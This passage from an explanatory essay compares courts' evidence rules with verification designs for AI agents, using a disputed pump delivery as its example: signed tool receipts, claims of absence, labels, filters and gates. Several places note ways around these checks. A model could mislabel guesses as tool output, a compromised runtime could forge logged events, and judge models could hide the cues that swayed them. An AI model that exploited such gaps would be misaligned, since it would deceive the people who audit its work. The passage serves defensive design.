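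The system depends partly on the model to supply accurate labels. Claude models supplied the labels about 92% of the time and open models about 85%, and a model that labelled every guess as tool output could get some of its guesses accepted. The checks for references to calls that never ran, wrong counts and false claims of absence do not depend on the labels. The signature formula as printed covers the two hashes but not the count or the key facts, so a developer should sign those as well or recompute them from the stored result.

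### Checking a claim about the carrier's log

Suppose the agent looks up the pump's consignment number and the tracking service returns one "delivered" scan, dated 6 March. The runtime issues a receipt with a count of one. The agent then answers, "The carrier scanned the pump as delivered on 6 March, after two attempts. It was one day late."

1. The checker finds the receipt in the runtime's records and recomputes the signature. A match means that the runtime issued this receipt and nobody has changed the signed fields since.
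2. It computes the hash of a request for the pump's consignment number and compares that with the hash in the receipt. If they differ, the agent looked up something else.
3. It computes the hash of the stored result, which confirms that this is the text the service returned.
4. It compares the claims with the result. The date matches, but "two attempts" has no support in a single scan, so the checker flags it.
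5. It treats "one day late" as an inference and looks for both premises. The delivery date is in this receipt, but the 5 March deadline needs another receipt showing that the agent opened the amendment.

The date would still pass every check if the driver had left the pump at the door on 5 March and scanned it the next morning. A receipt proves only what the service returned, not when the pump arrived. This problem appears in Basu's results, where claims that the system rated "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time and most of the exceptions accurately reported wrong tool data.

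### Who signs the record

In Basu's system, the same secret key creates and checks the signature, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable if the purchasing department only wants to catch its own agent's mistakes. A receipt would not convince the supplier, who could point out that the manufacturer controls the key.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has the service that receives the call do the signing, and compares the service to the named witnesses whose seals appear on Mesopotamian clay contracts. Under Figuera's protocol, Sello, the carrier would sign a receipt for each call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log that independent witnesses countersign. The manufacturer's agent could not forge a receipt without the carrier's key. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond of computing time. The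 receipt contains only hashes of the request and the result, so the owner still needs the original text to learn what the carrier returned. The main obstacle is that services gain little by issuing receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

Another approach is to record the whole run. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that logs an agent's model calls, tool calls and other actions, then adds a signature and a trusted timestamp. In tests, the system detected all three kinds of tampering tried and recorded every expected model and tool call, but its records were only about 65% complete when measured against all the types of evidence each test called for.

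NovaFabric can also replay a run. One mode executes nothing and lets an investigator step through the stored events. Another reuses the stored model responses but calls the tools again. Only two of ten tasks that used tools finished in that mode. In the pump example, a new call might return an entry that the carrier had since corrected, so an investigator should rely on the stored result.

| Record | Who signs | What a valid signature shows | Whom to trust |
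|---|---|---|---|
| Basu's receipt | The agent's runtime | The runtime recorded this result for this call | Whoever controls the runtime |
| Figuera's receipt | The service that received the call | The service recorded this request and result | The service, and the directory that lists its key |
| NovaFabric's sealed run | A holder of the operator's key | Nobody outside the trusted parties has changed the record since | The key holder and the recording software |

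A dishonest key holder can seal a false record, and no later check will detect it. Similarly, Brömme points out that in systems that publish a hash of each event, a compromised runtime can replace the real event with a harmless one before it computes the hash.

Nora Foundation's *An Engineer’s Tour of the Federal Rules of Evidence* matches the fields in its own format for records of what tools returned to the questions a court would ask. A content hash and a custody log help address authentication, and a link to the stored bytes helps address the requirement to produce the original. The hearsay question depends on the underlying document, so no field can settle it. For reliability, the format includes the results of rerunning the program that extracted the evidence, and it lists known gaps and tests that nobody ran.

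In the guide's worked example, a lawyer has to prove that a caseworker sent a text message to reschedule a parent's supervised visit. The record identifies the phone backup and the version of the extraction program, and states that only a telephone number links the message to the caseworker. That disclosure may be the most valuable part of the record, because it shows the other side what to challenge. The guide is less convincing when it treats identical output on a rerun as evidence of a known error rate, because a program that misreads a date will probably misread it the same way every time.

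### When silence in a record proves something

Claims of absence need more than a receipt, because a mistyped query also returns nothing.

Courts sometimes accept the absence of a record as evidence. vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a trial for stealing a rental car, in which the prosecution has to show that no customer had rented it at the time. A witness can testify that a search of the company's computer found no rental. Rule 803(7) allows this if the company regularly kept records of that kind of event and nothing suggests that the records are untrustworthy. According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code, if a record omits something it would ordinarily mention, the omission is satisfactory evidence that the thing did not happen.

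Rule 803(10) applies the same idea to public records, such as tax returns and firearm registrations. The text in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2012) also requires testimony or a certificate that "a diligent search failed to disclose" the record. This evidence can be used to prove that no record exists, or that an event never happened if a public office regularly recorded such events. In one case from the drafters' notes, a man was accused of posing as an envoy of the President, and a White House personnel officer swore that a search of the records showed no sign that he had ever worked there.

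UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* discusses whether the lack of North Carolina criminal appeals citing either rule would prove that nobody uses them. The lack of appeals would be weak evidence, because appeal courts mostly write about points that the parties dispute, so a rule that lawyers used every day without argument could be almost absent from their opinions.

Both the record and the search have to be good, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let c be the chance that the record would contain an event if it had happened, and s the chance that the search would find the entry. If the search always comes back empty when the event did not happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of "it did not happen" is:

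1 / (1 − c × s)

If the record contains 99% of events (c) and the search finds 99% of the entries (s), an empty result is about 50 times as likely when the event did not happen as when it did. If the search finds only half of the entries, that ratio falls to about 2:1, and even a complete record would not raise it above 2:1. Starting from even odds, an empty result would raise the probability that the event did not happen to 98% with the first search, but only to 66% with the second.

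An agent should therefore treat "no record found" as evidence that something did not happen only if:

- the search finished and returned an empty result, not an error or a partial one;
- the source regularly records this kind of event and is complete for the dates in question;
- the same type of query finds an event of this kind that is known to be in the source;
- the agent has tried the other names, numbers and places under which the entry might appear.

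Otherwise, it should report only what it searched and what came back.

The same conditions apply to signed receipts. An owner who finds no Sello receipt from the carrier cannot conclude that the agent never contacted the carrier, because carriers do not issue these receipts. Even if they did, a public log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check.

Suppose the supplier argues that the driver first came on 5 March, in time for the deadline, and found the warehouse closed. The carrier's log has no entry for a failed attempt. If the carrier requires drivers to scan failed attempts, and the agent's query finds such scans for other parcels, the missing entry is good evidence against the supplier. But if drivers record only half of their failed attempts, the entry is at most twice as likely to be missing when no driver came as when one did, and the agent should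 ask the carrier or the warehouse before relying on its absence.

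## Excluding a document or giving it less weight

The purchasing agent has two documents with known weaknesses. The supplier's email comes from a company that gains if the pump arrived early, and the colleague's summary omits the amendment. A developer could withhold these documents from the model or include them with a warning. Courts also choose between excluding evidence and letting the judge or jury decide how much weight to give it, and lawyers have argued about that choice for two hundred years.

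### Bentham, Thayer and the overtrusting reader

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, wanted courts to hear nearly all evidence, excluding it only when it would cause too much delay, expense or trouble. He thought judges could listen to rumours and discount them, as people do in daily life. Lawyers call this approach free proof.

James Bradley Thayer, an American legal scholar, argued in the 1890s that the rules of exclusion arose because judges wanted to keep some evidence from jurors, who were untrained and might give it too much weight. Other scholars, including Edmund Morgan, put more emphasis on the contest between the parties. Lawyers choose and shape the evidence they present, so the other side needs a chance to test it.

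If the problem is a poor reader, as one theory holds, better AI models will need fewer exclusions. They will help only partly if the other theory is right and the problem is one-sided evidence that nobody can test.

Bentham's approach depends on the reader weighing weak evidence well. Suppose the pump arrived on either 3 March or 6 March, and the other evidence makes 6 March 80% likely. An email gives the date as 3 March, and emails of this kind are right 60% of the time.

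| How the reader treats the email | Probability of 6 March |
|---|---|
| Weighs it correctly | 73% |
| Never sees it | 80% |
| Trusts it as if such emails were right 90% of the time | 31% |

A reader who weighs the email correctly gets the best estimate. Hiding the email moves the estimate by 7 points, while trusting it too much moves it by 42 points and reverses the answer. Excluding a document therefore makes sense when the reader would overvalue it badly enough, which researchers can test.

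### Courts that mostly weigh

England has abandoned the hearsay rule in civil cases. Under the *Civil Evidence Act 1995*, a court may not exclude evidence because it is hearsay, however many people passed the statement on. The court must instead consider anything that bears on the statement's reliability. Section 4 lists six factors, which work well as questions about the supplier's email:

| Factor in section 4 | Question about the email |
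|---|---|
| Whether the party could reasonably have called the person who made the statement | Does the clerk still work for the supplier? |
| Whether the statement dates from the time of the event | Did the clerk write it on 3 March or weeks later? |
| Multiple hearsay | Did the clerk copy the date from someone else? |
| A motive to conceal or misrepresent | Would a late delivery cost the supplier money? |
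| An edited account, a joint one, or one made for a particular purpose | Did the clerk write it to answer a complaint? |
| Signs of an attempt to prevent proper evaluation | Is the supplier withholding its dispatch records? |

The Act does not specify how much each factor counts. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020) suggests the same list to coroners, who investigate deaths, and warns that false motives can make it dangerous to give some evidence much weight.

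American administrative hearings, which decide matters such as benefits and professional licences, divide almost evenly between weighing questionable evidence and excluding it. In *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings*, Wang and Cheng imagine a nurse who may lose a licence because a coworker, who is unavailable to testify, wrote in an email that the nurse smelled of alcohol. A Florida judge would admit the email, because state law allows evidence "of a type commonly relied upon by reasonably prudent persons". A Tennessee judge who applied the ordinary rules would exclude it as hearsay. At a 2023 conference, 47% of the administrative judges surveyed said they would rather let parties present everything, and 53% said they would not.

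Free proof is also the norm in most of continental Europe, where trial judges find the facts themselves. Wang and Cheng point out that a judge who sits alone isn't screening evidence for anyone else, and has usually read a document before excluding it. They suggest giving such judges rules of inference instead, such as the presumption that a properly posted letter arrived. An AI system is closer to a jury trial in this respect, because a separate program can screen documents before the model reads them.

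### Who decides the preliminary facts

Under Rule 104(a), the judge usually has to find that a document more likely than not meets the conditions for its use. This standard now comes from a Supreme Court decision, *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), so the advisory committee wants to write it into the rule.

Rule 104(b) sets a lower standard for a document that is relevant only if some other fact is true. Suppose the manufacturer offers the supplier's email to explain why it booked an installation crew. The email is relevant for that purpose only if someone in the purchasing department had read it. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find that someone had.

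One reason for the split is that jurors can correct some mistakes on their own. If they decide that nobody read the email, they will see that it could not have caused the booking and will ignore it without being told. But they may still find a statement persuasive after learning that it is hearsay. Similarly, a developer can leave many questions of relevance to the model, but has more reason to let software decide whether a document is too unreliable to use.

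The committee now wants to drop Rule 104(b)'s separate category for relevance that depends on another fact, because all relevance depends on some condition. Furman notes that the current text, read literally, sets a higher standard for ordinary relevance than for this category. The proposal would apply the same test to all evidence, which is whether the fact-finder could reasonably find that it makes an important fact more or less probable. U.S. Courts is accepting comments until 15 February 2027.

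Under Rule 104(a), the judge also need not follow the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, when deciding these questions. A judge can therefore rely on a hearsay letter to decide whether another document is admissible, even if the jury is not allowed to see the letter. An agent could similarly use weak documents to find better ones.

### Telling people to ignore what they know

In the few mock-trial experiments on hearsay, mostly from the early 1990s, participants generally gave a secondhand account less weight than an eyewitness's, which gives Bentham some support. Asking people to ignore evidence altogether works less well. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and other psychologists pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that evidence ruled inadmissible still influenced verdicts after an instruction to disregard it, although explaining the ruling seemed to help.

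Even an obviously irrelevant number can be hard to ignore. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. The estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Legal training does not reliably solve the problem. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which applied the precedent. Law students had also disregarded sympathy. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares more models on a similar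 experiment, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

These results are encouraging, but disregarding sympathetic facts about a defendant is a different problem from handling an unreliable document. The model can treat everything it reads about the defendant as true and still classify it as legally irrelevant. A false delivery date is highly relevant, and the model has to avoid treating it as true.

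### Telling models to ignore a document

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured whether models ignore bad sources when told to. The test used generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of an encyclopedia, a newspaper, web forums and fan fiction. In one story, a mother waiting for news about her son's care remembers reading that an agency had a budget of $9.5 billion.

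In the hardest task, the model received one untrustworthy source among 15 irrelevant documents. Its instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if it had nothing better. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the bad source's claim almost every time. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the bad source. They could also identify the better sources when asked directly, so they seem to have had the knowledge but not used it consistently. Models that reasoned step by step did best. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

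Kapetanovic and colleagues tested models that grade other models' work. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing a low score that supposedly came from an earlier review but was in fact random. They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two average scores / typical spread of the scores

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores after seeing the earlier one, with effects of up to 0.71 in size. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points, and it accepted 22 percentage points fewer texts. (The prompt also gave an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole effect.)

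A warning to disregard the earlier review had mixed results. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. But when the same model classified 219 business messages, the warning helped. Without it, seeing a wrong label cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With it, accuracy was 74% whether or not the model saw the label. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant material wherever possible.

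A model can also follow an instruction to avoid some material and still be influenced by it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept never named it, but their text remained slightly closer to it in meaning (d = 0.23). The effect is small and probably harmless in most answers, but it means that searching an answer for a forbidden document's words cannot prove that the document had no influence.

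### A warning can work like a switch

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) ran the most useful test for this question in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. Four models checked whether answers cited technical standards that newer standards had replaced. The models could read summaries of the old and new standards, and in some versions of the test they also received an entry from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from that record, so for 24 outdated citations it wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

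| Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | No record | Record presented as fact | Record marked "unverified" | Warning that the record has gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The labels restored most of the lost catches for three of the four models. Changing "in force" to the more careful "no replacement recorded" did not, even though the new wording was true, so a label evidently has to mention the risk of error.

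But the models do not seem to have weighed the record more carefully after a warning. The researchers also included 48 standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced, which the record correctly listed as in force. When GPT-5.5 relied on the record, it wrongly flagged none of them. After the warning it wrongly flagged eight, the same number as with no record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning mostly made the models go back to judging from the texts alone. A developer who labels documents with six levels of trust may therefore get only two kinds of behaviour.

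Labels also get separated from documents. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 145 retracted papers in a collection used to train models and found that for 115 of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Even a label that stays attached may have little effect in training. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models absorbed false claims from training documents even when the documents began with a statement that the claims were false. A system that retrieves documents can at least attach a document's warning each time it uses that document.

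### Withdrawing a document afterwards

Sometimes an agent learns that a document is unreliable only after using it. When a jury has already heard unreliable evidence, the judge tells the jury to disregard it, and a developer might similarly tell the model to ignore the document. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) found that models often overreact to such a message.

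In the researchers' simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, so the model chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority and asked again. In half the cases, B also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same. Ten models with downloadable weights gave the right answer only 46.7% of the time in these cases, compared with 93.1% when the answer should have changed. The models seem to have rejected B because one reason for choosing it had been withdrawn, even though its score was still reason enough to choose it.

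Reasoning briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across four kinds of task in the five models tested. Further training worked better, but mostly on the kind of task the model had trained on.

Suppose the agent dates the pump's arrival to 6 March from the carrier's log and a warehouse receipt, and the carrier then withdraws the log entry. The receipt still supports 6 March, but a model told to ignore the log might drop the date. Starting a new run without the log is safer. Courts can also start again, by declaring a mistrial and using another jury, but that is very expensive, while repeating an agent's run might cost a few cents.

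### Filters, labels and gates

A developer can filter out a doubtful document before the model reads it, label it, or let the model read it but use software to prevent the document from supporting certain claims or actions.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a form of filtering in which a program lowers the rank of retrieved passages from less reliable kinds of source, so fewer of them reach the model. Its evaluation covers only attacks in which the stored source type identifies the bad documents. A filter is the best protection against a planted document that contains instructions, because the instructions never reach the model. But it also removes true statements from weak sources, and nobody reading the answer will know what is missing. In court, a party that wants to appeal an exclusion normally has to put the substance of the evidence on record.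 Similarly, a filter should keep a record of what it removed and why.

*ReliableRAG* (2026) labels each document with a credibility score from 0 to 10. To test it, the researchers add three invented documents that support the same wrong answer. In one version, they fix the scores at 10 for Wikipedia passages and 1 for the invented documents, which shows the best the system can do. In the other, a model assigns the scores, as it would in practice. Labels keep more information than a filter, but they depend on the model responding to them sensibly, and the results from Shah and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will.

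With a gate, the model may read the colleague's summary and use it to find the contract, but it cannot cite the summary for the deadline. Three papers from 2026 describe this kind of gate.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) gives each piece of evidence one of four grades: verified, supported, plausible or speculative. Software can lower a grade but never raise it, so a conclusion cannot have a higher grade than its weakest premise. If the carrier's scan is verified but the deadline comes from the colleague's summary and is only plausible, "the pump was late" is also only plausible. To state it as verified, the agent has to open the contract and the amendment. A proof-checking program called Lean enforces the rule against raising grades, and only the software that runs the tools can introduce a tool result as evidence.

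On 120 numerical questions about tables, the system answered all 120 correctly. The same model with the same tools but no gate got 114 right. When Ren changed facts in the tables, the gated system always followed the table, while an ungated Claude Sonnet with tools did so 80% to 90% of the time. In these main tests, the system started from a formal version of each question that had already passed checks. When the models had to translate the questions themselves, Sonnet got the meaning wrong in 3.3% of cases and Opus, another Claude model, in 1.7%. The gate cannot catch such an error, because the proof is valid but for the wrong question.

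All of Ren's results are on tables. Emails and contracts are harder, because somebody has to define in advance what each kind of document can prove. The grades also don't account for corroboration. Three independent records that are each graded plausible can together be strong evidence, but under this rule their shared conclusion is still graded plausible.

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, specify a protocol for payments between agents. The parties agree in advance on an admissibility floor, which is the weakest class of evidence that may support a payment. Several checkers then examine the work and declare what evidence they relied on, and better classes of evidence give their votes more weight. If everyone follows the protocol, no significant payment can rest on evidence below the floor. This guarantee concerns the specification and assumes that the evidence is in the right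 class to begin with. It would not help if someone classed a forged delivery note as a reliable receipt.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, applies a gate to engineering work, such as releasing software or manufacturing a circuit board. Each source has a profile of what it can establish:

what the gate accepts = what the source claims ∩ what its profile allows

The symbol ∩ means that a property must be in both sets. A passing software test, for example, cannot establish that a person approved the release. For the pump, the carrier's log could establish the time of a scan but not the contract deadline. Evidence that contradicts a claim also blocks it, and the software checks everything again just before acting, in case something has changed. Koch acknowledges that the tests so far show only that the software follows its own rules in the scenarios written for it,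 not that it makes real projects safer.

| Design | Main weakness | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Loses true statements without the reader knowing | A controlled test in which the source type identified the bad documents |
| Label | The model may ignore the label or the whole document | Mixed results that depend on the model and the wording |
| Gate | Depends on correct grades, and a barred document can still influence the model | Good results on tables, but mostly proposals elsewhere |

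A label is probably enough when a document is doubtful but useful, the model is strong, and better evidence is also in its input, as with the supplier's email. A document with no legitimate use, such as a known forgery or a file with planted instructions, should not reach the model. A gate is worth the effort when the answer leads to an action that is hard to undo.

### False claims admitted and true claims lost

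Any of these controls can be more or less strict, and Shah and colleagues' results give realistic numbers for choosing how strict to be. Suppose a company has GPT-5.5 check 1,000 answers. In 100 of them, the cited document has been replaced. In the other 900, a newer document updates the cited one but leaves it in force. The company's record omits half of the replacements, as in the experiment.

| How the checker treats the record | False answers admitted | True answers rejected |
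|---|---|---|
| As fact | 31 | 0 |
| With a warning that it has gaps | 2 | 150 |

The warning keeps out 29 more false answers but loses 150 true ones. It is worthwhile only if:

29 × cost of a false answer > 150 × cost of a lost true answer

For the warning to be worthwhile, a false answer would therefore have to do at least five times as much harm as the loss of a true one. That could easily be the case for a contract deadline, but not for background reading. If half of the answers were false instead of a tenth, the warning would keep out 146 false answers and lose 83 true ones, and would be worthwhile even if both errors did equal harm.

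The losses in the example are larger than usual, because most valid documents do not have a newer one that looks like a replacement. On the other kinds of correct answer in the experiment, GPT-5.5 raised at most one false alarm in 48. Completing the record would be better still, since with a correct record GPT-5.5 caught all 48 outdated citations and raised no false alarms about replacement.

A check can also exclude too little. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 well-known retracted articles, giving them only the title and abstract. The models' answers wrongly classed between 82% and 88% as not retracted. In a separate test on 34,070 valid articles, there were only 55 false claims of retraction. Such a check would exclude few valid documents, but only because it excludes very few documents of any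 kind.

### Nobody to object

A serious objection to borrowing from courts at all is that their rules depend on an opponent to object, and most AI answers have none. Legal systems that weigh evidence instead of excluding it also depend on an opponent, because the court weighs a statement that the other side has had a chance to challenge. The English Act requires a party to give notice of hearsay, and court rules can let the other side call the person who made the statement for cross-examination. The other side can also attack that person's credibility even if that person does not testify.

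Some tribunals work without two opposing sides. In American disability benefit hearings, the government usually sends no lawyer, and the judge has a duty to investigate the facts both for and against the claim. The Social Security Administration issues more than 500,000 hearing and appeal decisions a year. These hearings suggest that a fact-finder can partly replace an opponent by looking for contrary evidence itself. An AI agent can do the same, but a model that has already reached an answer may search less thoroughly.

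A second model could act as the opponent, but the experiment on outdated standards shows how easily it can fail. The checkers let most of the citations they missed pass without comment, even though they had the newer standard. The reply form was part of the problem, at least for Gemini. When the researchers added a code for a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations that the record had missed, while the other models used it at most three times. A reviewer should therefore have an explicit way to object, and it should not see the first model's verdict, because earlier scores strongly affected the graders.

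Asking the reviewer whether something improper influenced it doesn't help much. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models often changed their verdicts because of superficial cues, such as a text's supposed source, without acknowledging the cues.

A reviewing model also faces no penalty for missing an error. *RAILS* describes earlier protocols that try to create an incentive by letting challengers stake money on exposing mistakes. This may encourage challengers to look for large, easily proved errors, but they still need access to the documents, and a company will not show its contracts to strangers.

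When a decision would hurt someone, the best substitute may be that person. Before the manufacturer deducts $5,000 from the supplier's invoice, its agent could send the supplier the carrier's scan, the amendment and the clause that defines delivery, and ask for anything that contradicts them. The supplier has a motive to object, its own records, and perhaps a clerk who remembers the order. The supplier isn't neutral, and its reply might take a week. But if the carrier's driver left the pump at the door on 5 March and scanned it the next morning, the supplier is most likely to find out.
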